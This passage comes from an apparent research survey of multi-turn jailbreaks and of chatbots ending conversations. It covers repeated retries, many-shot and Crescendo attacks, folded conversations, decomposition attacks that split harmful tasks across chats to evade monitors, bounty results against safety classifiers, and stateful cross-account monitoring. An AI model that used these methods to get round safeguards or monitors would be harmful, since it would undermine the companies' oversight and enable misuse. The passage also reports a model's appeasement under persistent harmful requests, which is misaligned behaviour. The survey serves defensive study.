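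Many of the harmful answers that repetition produces lack usable detail. In another of their tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tries produced some harmful answer for 67 of 100 goals but usable specifics for only 24. A prompt that works once may also fail when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts a goal as broken only if all k attempts succeed. For a single goal, this has probability pᵏ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. At 20%, three successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. This unreliability doesn't matter to an attacker who wants one answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to pass on a method or needs a long series of related answers.

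Repetition and conversation history can also work together. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which the chatbot complies. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. The invented history raised p in the formula, and the retries raised k. An attacker could do both without holding a conversation, since the history was already written into the prompt.

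### Conversations folded into one message

If turns matter mainly as extra chances, a conversation that succeeded should also work when its user messages are sent as one. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this on the 537 human jailbreak conversations that Li and colleagues had published. They combined the user's messages from each conversation into a single message, without the model's replies, using three fixed layouts. They then ran the original conversations and the single-message versions on four models.

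| Model | Original conversation | Single message, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues' headline results come from the last column, where a goal counts as broken if any of the three layouts worked. This favours the single messages by giving them three tries against the conversation's one, and sceptics of multi-turn results complain about the same advantage of extra tries. Taken separately, the layouts beat the original conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six.

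A draw still helps the repeated-trying view, because the single messages contained only the user's side of the conversation and, on average, less than half as much text. Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-message version had also included the model's earlier replies. However, when Ha and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, those with the judge's maximum score, the original conversations did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The single messages were also easier to catch. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed 66.1% of the conversations and 57–59% of the single messages, depending on the layout.

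In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) dropped the earliest messages from successful automated attacks instead of merging turns. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack had. The average was 51% in the largest test, which used 111 successful five-turn attacks. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their last message.

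So once a successful attack has been found, it often works without much of its conversation history. The attacker may still have needed that history to work out what to ask, as Wei and colleagues point out. The same applies to the folded conversations, since people had found every one of them by talking to a model over several turns. These experiments don't show whether the attacker could have found the attack as quickly by sending separate messages.

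### Five attacks with equal budgets

If persistence is mostly repeated trying, multi-turn attacks should lose much of their success when researchers restrict the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *MT-JailBench*. They tried to get GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models to meet 159 harmful goals, using Crescendo and four other published attacks:

- Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) builds on small concessions.
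- Chain of Attack can go back repeatedly when a line of questioning fails.
- ActorBreaker can switch between different ways into the same topic.
- X-Teaming can restart with a different strategy.

In the abundant setting, each attack ran as its inventors had configured it, with up to 50 interactions with the target model. In the limited setting, each attack had at most 10 interactions, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers scored the results in two ways, first with each attack's usual judge and then by requiring three different judges to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the most resistant of the four models.

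| Attack on GPT-5 | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker rely most on searching, and they lost between 12 and 36 percentage points across the four models. Repeated trying could explain losses of this size. If ten interactions break 45.9% of goals and each further block of ten has the same independent chance, fifty would break about 95%. Chain of Attack reached only 81.1%, and X-Teaming and ActorBreaker also gained less from the larger budget than this formula predicts. This would happen if some goals were harder to break than others,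 so the results don't require an attack to grow more powerful as it proceeds.

Crescendo's success rate, by contrast, changed by no more than five points on any of the four models, and it was slightly higher on GPT-4o with the smaller budget. Foot-in-the-Door was also fairly stable. Extra interactions evidently don't help every attack, and how much they help depends largely on whether the attack uses them to start over.

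For some attacks, the choice of judge mattered even more than the budget. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, while Crescendo's fell by between 5 and 10 points on every model. Requiring agreement will exclude some real successes, but a lenient judge is a particular problem when measuring persistence, because each try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly passes 2% of harmless answers would report at least one false success in 87% of runs of 100 tries. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand for this reason.

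Zhang and colleagues then asked whether an attacker needs a variety of plans or can rerun the same one. X-Teaming prepares a pool of distinct strategies and uses a new one for each run. Crescendo has a single overall strategy, but its messages vary at random between runs. With the rest of the attack held constant, Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more gradually and ended at about the same level. Random variation within one good plan therefore worked about as well as a prepared set of different plans.

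This is probably the best evidence for the repeated-trying view, but both restart strategies the researchers compared repeated whole conversations rather than single messages. An attacker who copied the more successful strategy would abandon failed conversations freely but still need several turns in each new one.

### What long effort achieves against layered defences

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models with little protection beyond their own training. When a company adds strong safety classifiers, each attempt can become so unlikely to succeed that blind repetition achieves little.

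Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first large trials of such a system. The classifiers learned from examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Over two months, 183 participants in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by them. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this trial meant one method that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

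In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. None of them got past all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

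The successes came at the end of the week, which suggests that participants built on what they had learned, since independent attempts might have succeeded at any point. However, clearing eight questions takes time anyway, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn more effort. The conditions also favoured persistence, because an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, the company could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them.

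Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested four later versions of the system. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 in the oldest of the four over 695,000 attempts. They found one in the newest, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, over about 198,000 attempts, and finding it took 30 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version and found no universal jailbreak.

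At a rate of one success in 198,000 attempts, even 10,000 independent tries would have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one success. The improvement over the oldest version is less certain than it appears from the raw counts. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance.

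Who the attacker is also matters as much as the number of attempts. On one of the intermediate versions, participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success is hard to explain as the result of more attempts of the same kind.

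The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures persistence by how much time experts spend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations since November 2023. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

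*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The gains were uneven because companies had concentrated on the most dangerous subjects. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Safeguards also varied between companies. Some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about 5 hours. These figures date from December 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

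Expert attackers spend their hours searching, and they learn something from each failure about where to look next, so their work isn't equivalent to a series of independent tries. Someone who has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can use it again on the next question, at least until the maker fixes the weakness. If the tries were independent, the second forbidden answer would take about as long to get as the first.

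Attackers who open a new chat still know what they learned from earlier ones, even though the model has no record of them. They can keep notes, share them and test a revised approach in the new chat. Learning between attempts goes beyond the simplest version of the repeated-trying view, but it doesn't imply that an attack's success must come from the conversation itself.

### Attacks that read the replies

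Defenders of multi-turn attacks reply that persistence helps because each answer lets the attacker write a better next message. *MT-JailBench* supports this. In the limited setting, with all three judges in agreement, the two attacks that write each message after reading the model's replies did best. Crescendo led on three of the four models, with 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B. X-Teaming came second on those three and led on GPT-5 with 25.2%. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The best of them, Chain of Attack, reached 44.7% on GPT-4o and 11.3% on GPT-5.

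All five attacks had the same budget, so the number of permitted tries can't explain these gaps. When Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo another attack's method of writing messages, its success rate fell substantially. Changing how it revised failed messages or when it retried made less difference. The attacks also differ in other ways, and the researchers say only that better use of the model's replies may explain the result. Still, an attacker who only repeated a fixed set of messages would give up something valuable.

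All five attacks also took place within conversations. No attacker read a reply, closed the chat and used what they had learned to write a new opening message. An attacker who did this would get feedback without building up a conversation history. Comparing that attacker with Crescendo, using the same number of messages, would separate the effect of what the attacker learns from the effect of the conversation on the model.

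## How chatbots end conversations and the case for doing so

Since 2023, some companies have cut off conversations by setting a fixed limit, using a classifier or letting the model end the chat. Supporters argue this makes jailbreaking harder, but the companies mostly introduced it for other reasons.

### Bing Chat's turn limit

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". It said it hadn't anticipated such long chats. The cap followed many published examples of the chatbot misbehaving, from gaslighting to accidental racism, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

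Microsoft also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor measure of how many people the cap affected. If each turn counts as two messages, a 50-message chat is 25 turns long, five times the limit. Microsoft didn't say how many chats ran from 6 to 24 turns, which would also have hit the cap.

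Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and promised 100 per day soon. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported that the session limit then rose to 8. That week Microsoft had also introduced a tagging system to help the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies. gHacks took the higher limit as a sign that the tags were working. The cap seems to have been a temporary measure to limit errors caused by the model confusing these sources.

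Even so, the two limits would have hindered both kinds of persistence. The five-turn limit was too low for the ten-turn Crescendo attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran. The daily limit of 50 messages restricted repeated attempts, no matter how many conversations an attacker started.

Bing Chat could also end a conversation before it reached the cap. According to Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, an automated classifier could trigger the ending, or the model could follow standing instructions to stop responding in a confrontation and to disengage when it detected "adversarial behaviors". Users complained that Bing ended chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output.

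### Claude's ability to end a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) reserves it for extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The model makes the decision and carries it out by calling a tool, a command that the surrounding software executes. Ensign and colleagues also list the rules that accompany the tool. Together, the two sources describe this process:

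1. The user makes a harmful request or abuses the model. Claude refuses and tries to steer the conversation somewhere more productive.
2. The user persists through several such attempts, until Claude judges that there is no hope of a useful exchange.
3. Claude explicitly warns the user that it may end the chat.
4. If the warning doesn't help, Claude calls the tool, and the software accepts no further messages in that conversation.

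Claude may also end a chat if the user asks, after checking that the user understands the ending is permanent. In either case, the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A person in crisis might lose help they need if the chat closed. But this exception also covers a user who seems about to commit violence, so Claude has to keep talking to some of the people whose requests are most alarming, though it can still refuse those requests.

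Anthropic says it developed its conversation-ending feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. It adds that the feature has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", but doesn't explain what that relevance is or claim that the feature prevents jailbreaks.

The decision drew on a welfare assessment of Opus 4 before its release. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, and it showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. Anthropic's examples include requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable large-scale violence. These reactions arose mainly when users persisted after repeated refusals. The feature therefore responds to behaviour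 that looks much like a persistent jailbreak attempt, though Anthropic built it for another purpose.

According to Vice, only the Opus models had the feature at launch, so users needed a paid subscription. It was also hard to trigger. When a reporter tried for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting. In *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, Mehta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a similar tool and found that it sometimes left when users persisted with harmful requests, but never over verbal abuse alone. Mehta notes that the feature had by then also reached Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

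### The 2026 rule against cruelty

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its usage policy would forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" from 12 November. The company said the ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The policy exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, and model testing and research.

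EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that the main response to such abuse is still to let Claude end the conversation, on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new rule doesn't mention banning users. However, Anthropic can apply its usual account penalties to a breach of any part of the policy. The rule therefore gives Anthropic grounds to penalise an account for behaviour that previously might only have led Claude to end a chat.

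Most jailbreakers don't break this rule, because they have a purpose. Someone who spends an evening trying to extract weapons instructions wants the instructions, even if they are rude to the model. Unauthorised jailbreaking does break a separate Anthropic rule, and the new exemption for testing doesn't lift that rule.

### Classifier stops and timed lockouts

A safety classifier can interrupt a chat without any decision by the model. Depending on the product, the software may then withhold one reply, close the conversation or pass it to another model. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users continue interrupted conversations by switching to the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less dangerous if misused. This saves an innocent user from starting again. An attacker also keeps the conversation, but loses access to the more capable model.

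A classifier can act on the first suspicious message, whereas Claude is supposed to end a chat only after trying several times to redirect the user and failing. A classifier is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs only one message, but it can also interrupt an innocent user before they have a chance to explain.

Some products block users for a time. Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets the model choose how long to block a user. According to Ensign and colleagues, the block covers all of the user's chats and can become longer or permanent after repeated or very serious misconduct. Permanent blocks have mostly followed abuse or serious violations of the app's terms. Unlike a Claude user, a blocked Auren user can't just open another chat.

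Ensign and colleagues suggest that other chatbots could use similar steps, starting with a timeout on one chat and extending it to the whole account if necessary. They also propose letting the model stay silent without closing the conversation, so that it could resume answering if the user calmed down or changed the subject.

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced a time limit in October 2025 to protect its users, after lawsuits over harm to children. It said it would limit under-18s to two hours a day and later bar them from its chatbots (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The time limit depends on the user's age and time spent, so it applies equally to a teenager attempting a jailbreak and one chatting harmlessly.

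Claude's ability to decide for itself when to end a conversation remains unusual among the major chatbots. In May 2026, Mehta wrote that OpenAI, Google and Meta had no publicly documented equivalent. The comparison didn't include xAI, which makes Grok.

It is also unclear how often Claude uses the ability. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic published no figures in 2025 or with the new policy. The company says the vast majority of users will never notice the feature, but that would be true whether it affected one user in a hundred or one in a million. Microsoft's 1% figure can't be used as an estimate, because it describes how long chats were before the cap, not how often the cap ended them.

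### How ending a chat could hinder an attacker

The most direct security argument for ending a chat is that it takes away the history the attacker has built up. For example, Meincke and colleagues found that attackers gain an advantage by getting an easier question answered first. Ending the chat removes that advantage, at least until the attacker rebuilds the earlier exchange.

Ending a chat helps only if it happens before the model gives the forbidden answer. A turn cap closes every conversation after the same number of turns, even if nothing looks suspicious. Claude ends a chat only after it has refused and redirected the user several times, but a well-executed Crescendo attack might succeed without provoking any refusals. Claude's ability to end chats is therefore better suited to stopping people who openly keep pushing than those who escalate gradually.

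A model may sometimes leave a conversation even when it would not refuse the request. Ensign and colleagues tested this on two small Qwen models by adding a jailbreak prompt, and a reply in which the model went along with it, before each harmful request. The jailbreaks tended to make the models refuse less often but leave more often. If larger models behave the same way, giving them an exit could stop some attacks that get past trained refusal. But the researchers only estimated how often the models would leave without refusing. They measured refusals in runs where the model had no exit, then multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving, which assumes that the two are unrelated for any given request.

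Mehta found a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a harmful question in full and continued the conversation, even though it had the exit tool available. The tool only helps if the model recognises that something is wrong.

Having the option to leave also didn't make the model write more forcefully. Mehta compared 96 conversations in which Claude had a tool for ending the conversation with 112 in which it didn't, and had another copy of the model rate the transcripts. When users persisted with harmful requests, the model's appeasement score was 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale if it had the tool (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.88), while its firmness hardly changed. The sample was small, with only 16 such conversations in the group with the tool, but the results don't support the idea that being able to leave strengthens a model's refusals before it leaves.

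A second security argument is that ending the chat limits how many times someone can ask. Suppose each message after the first refusal has an independent 2% chance of getting the forbidden answer. An attacker who sent thirty more messages would succeed about 45% of the time, but only about 6% of the time if the chat closed after three. The attacker could still make the remaining attempts in new chats unless something also limited the total, as Bing's daily cap did.

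Starting again can also take a lot of work. Suppose an attack needs seven messages of preparation before a final request that succeeds one time in five. If the attacker could repeat the final request in the same conversation, and earlier refusals made no difference, they would need 12 messages on average. If each failure closed the chat and forced them to repeat the preparation, they would need 40.

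The extra 28 messages might discourage someone typing by hand, but an automated attack could send them easily. Claude's users can avoid most of the extra work by editing an earlier message. Anthropic kept that option so that people wouldn't lose important long-running conversations, even though it makes the feature less of an obstacle for attackers.

Closing a chat may also teach users what behaviour is acceptable. In *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the feature might be reasonable even if the model isn't conscious, because if people learn social habits from chatbots, bad behaviour should probably have consequences. A closed chat is a clearer consequence than a refusal, because after a refusal the user can carry on as before.

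Supporters can also argue that ordinary users lose little, because few of them persist with abuse or harmful requests. This is plausible for Claude, which must try several times to redirect the user and give a warning before ending a conversation. Bing's users had less protection, and their complaints suggest that how much users lose depends heavily on how readily a chatbot ends conversations.

### The case for sparing the model

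The welfare argument for ending conversations doesn't depend on preventing jailbreaks. If repeated abuse or harmful requests are bad for a model, closing the chat stops them in that conversation, even if the user later gets the forbidden answer from another company's chatbot.

In *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* (2025), Robert Long of Eleos, an organisation that researches AI welfare, tentatively concludes that giving Claude a limited ability to leave conversations is reasonable. Long thinks Claude is unlikely to be conscious, but considers the question very uncertain. Eleos looks for measures that would make sense even if today's systems probably can't suffer, and favours those that serve other purposes as well as welfare, avoid major drawbacks and risks, and keep options open as people learn more.

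Even a small chance that Claude can suffer could justify the feature if the feature has almost no drawbacks. Estimates of that chance vary. According to Goa, Kyle Fish, a welfare researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, told the *New York Times* in April 2025 that there was roughly a 15% chance that Claude or another model was conscious.

Ensign and colleagues give further reasons for letting models end conversations. A user can abuse a model until it expresses apparent distress and asks to stop, but a model that can't leave must keep replying. Letting it leave would extend the norm of voluntary consent to AI systems, if consent means anything for them. The researchers also speculate that models, like people, are more likely to misbehave in situations that conflict with their preferences. If so, letting models leave could have safety benefits unrelated to jailbreaking.

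Critics such as the writer Erik Hoel object to treating chatbots as if they might be conscious. Hoel argues that researchers are "jumping the gun" and shouldn't trust models' statements about their own experiences. Long largely agrees with him on both points, but replies that the case for letting chatbots end conversations doesn't depend on their being conscious or on those statements.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, raises a different objection. Goa reports that Suleyman considers Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real. He also warns that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. His warning challenges the assumption that the feature has little downside. Closing a few chats does little harm, but the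 eventual harm could be much greater if the practice encourages models or the public to believe that AI systems have rights.

Even people who take AI welfare seriously disagree about whether ending a conversation would be good for the model. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue that letting Claude end a distressing chat "could be akin to unintended suicide". This would be a serious concern if the being with interests existed only within that conversation, because it would cease to exist when the chat closed. It would matter much less if the interests belonged to the model as a whole, which continues in other conversations.

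A chatbot's stated preferences don't settle whether it should end conversations. Mehta cites Anthropic's welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which listed the ability to leave some interactions among the model's preferences. But when interviewers asked directly, the model answered that in most cases it would rather try to help abusive users than leave.

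## The view that ending a conversation only moves the attempt

Sceptics expect that users will often go straight to a new chat when one is ended, which would greatly weaken the security case for ending chats but not the welfare case. They think the conversation is the wrong thing to act on, because the attacker can continue without it. Closing a chat takes away the conversation history, but the attacker still has an account and what they learned from the last attempt.

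### What stays open after Claude ends a chat

When Claude ends a chat, Anthropic blocks new messages in that conversation only. The user can continue any other chat, including one with the same goal, or start a new one immediately. Ending the chat changes almost nothing for an attacker who relies on repeated, independent tries, because each try has the same chance of success in a new chat.

An attacker who depends on the conversation history has more to lose when a chat ends, but can keep much of that history. The attacker can edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there in a new branch. The new branch can keep the attacker's preparation and leave out the refusals that led Claude to end the chat. Even if Anthropic removed this option, an attacker who had saved the text could paste it into a new chat, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their Crescendo histories.

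Ending a conversation in the app doesn't restrict developers who use the API, since they usually supply the conversation history themselves. They can give Claude a tool for leaving, as Mehta did, but their own software has to carry out the command, and an attacker could write software that ignores it. Ending a conversation over an API works only when the developer wants it to, as Auren's developer does when it blocks its own users.

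### Harmful tasks split across chats

Some misuse never gives a chatbot a reason to end the conversation. In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, because the model gives only answers that its maker allows. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harm appears only in the combination. If each request goes into its own chat, no chat contains a string of refusals or an openly harmful aim, so neither the model nor a classifier that reads one chat at a time has grounds to close it.

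Criminals and spies already spread their operations across separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. Separate software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work and passed them to Claude. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from different sessions.

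*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from splitting a task. The researchers assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that Claude models refused and weak open models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly and refused nearly all the rest. The researchers then had a small model break each question into innocuous ones, put those to GPT-5 and use the replies to choose an answer. The small model was right 50.6% of the time, although it had done little better than guessing on its own. Crescendo, with the same limit of twelve calls to GPT-5 per question, reached 13.0%.

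The advantage of splitting questions depended on how often the target refused. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions when asked directly, and splitting them raised that by only a few points. Splitting therefore matters most against well-defended models, where ending conversations is also most likely to matter. However, the test measured correct answers to exam-style questions, and completing a dangerous project takes much more than that.

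The pieces were also hard to recognise. Brown and colleagues tested whether the classifier Llama Guard 3 could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of similar questions that models normally answer. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

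Detection is easier when all the pieces stay in one conversation, but closing that conversation at the right moment is still difficult. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, simulated AI agents carrying out harmful and harmless series of requests, typically about seven requests long. Their better monitors distinguished the two kinds well (AUC 0.95). The researchers also tested timing, giving a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of its goal. All 17 monitor set-ups did poorly on the split tasks, even though this stretch had a median length of 10 messages. A company that acted on these alarms would close some conversations before anything harmful had happened and others after the agent had completed its goal.

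### Watching a series of queries

The sceptics' remedy is to follow the user from one chat to the next. The idea of detecting an attack from a series of queries is older than today's chatbots and comes from research on image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a way to catch people making adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find such a picture by trial and error, submitting many nearly identical versions. The defence computed the average distance between each new picture and the most similar earlier pictures from the same account, and raised an alarm if that distance was too small. The researchers set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm.

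The attacker would lose an account with each alarm, so Chen and colleagues judged their defence by how many accounts an attacker would need before succeeding. The same measure is useful for chatbots. Suppose each try has an independent 2% chance of success and the company bans an account after three tries. Each account then has a 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, chance of success, so the attacker needs 17 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a different person's passport, but only a nuisance if an email address is enough. Chen and colleagues assumed that each account would require something like a valid credit card or phone number.

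A year later, *Blacklight* (2020) presented another defence for image classifiers and criticised the earlier one for resetting its detector after every alarm. Because of these resets, the earlier defence caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. A chatbot company that discarded its record of a user's behaviour whenever a chat closed would have much the same problem.

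In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues applied the approach to chatbot users. Their defence kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from as many as 400, and had a model read them together. Because it chose the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent, a burst of innocent questions couldn't displace the evidence. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to connect the prompts. An attacker who surrounded the harmful prompts with enough harmless ones could still cause many false alarms. The method also assumes that the company can trace the prompts to one user.

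Brown's 2026 study dropped that assumption and looked for related activity across accounts. The monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary safety monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The software represents the request as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar earlier requests from any account.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or the cluster has built up enough mildly suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the worst of them together.
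4. That model decides whether to allow the latest request.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyber attacks hidden among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of wrongful refusals caught 55%. This moderate advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and a large company's traffic would presumably contain a far smaller proportion of attacks. At 1.47%, a million harmless conversations would include 14,700 with a wrongful refusal.

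In the same study, six testers spent two months attacking the monitor with ordinary jailbreaks, using 1,159 user IDs and nearly 3,000 sessions. Unexpectedly, the monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak even after changing IDs. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early on and then levelled off. This supports the sceptics' claim that much of the evidence about a persistent attacker lies outside the current chat. It also suggests that such a monitor would lose little evidence when a chat was closed, as long as it could read the next one. However, the six testers may share habits that other attackers don't have, and they could see the monitor's scores as they worked.

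### When accounts can't be linked

Tracking users becomes much harder if an attacker can keep appearing as someone new. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do in that case. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a program. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will assemble the pieces into something dangerous. If the company can't tell these cases apart from its records, it must treat them alike whatever rule it applies, so it will either refuse the strangers or supply the attacker.

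The researchers illustrated the problem with 91 synthetic cyber tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They gave a monitor perfect knowledge of what each answer would contribute to a harmful task, then varied how it grouped the requests:

| How the monitor grouped requests | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same pieces that it refused |
|---|---|---|
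| By visible identity, with the attacker using new ones | 100% | 0% |
| All users together | 0% | 22.34% |
| By who would actually combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The monitor interpreted the requests equally well in all three cases, so better classifiers wouldn't solve the problem. It lacked information about who would receive the answers, and no real company has all of that information.

Practical defences did no better. Sun and colleagues allowed them to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On kinds of task that were new to them, the defences that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt, and all of them with one retry. One of the defences, adapted from the clustering monitor in Brown's 2026 study, stopped no attacks within these limits.

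The two groups' results differ largely because their tests included different kinds of innocent users. In Brown's experiments, most of the harmless traffic was about other things, so a cluster of similar security requests stood out. Sun and colleagues used innocent users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic probably falls between the two and varies by subject. Many programmers need the same networking code, while few people ask how to handle a particular pathogen. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show how often attackers pool answers or how well companies can link accounts. They conclude that effective protection requires either reliable linkage or making new identities and retries burdensome for the attacker.

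### Warnings, restrictions and bans

Companies already track users across chats to some extent. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations and may act against the account. As a milder measure, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, it may make its safety filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, then relax them after a period with few or no violations. Unlike ending a conversation, this would still affect an attacker's later chats, making each new attempt less likely to succeed.

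Anthropic has monitored Claude's computer use by having a model summarise activity and then summarise the summaries, so that staff can identify users whose overall behaviour looks harmful. Staff review these users before the company takes action. OpenAI warns account holders and lets them appeal, according to its page *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*. OpenAI's safety summaries also carry some warning signs from one chat to another.

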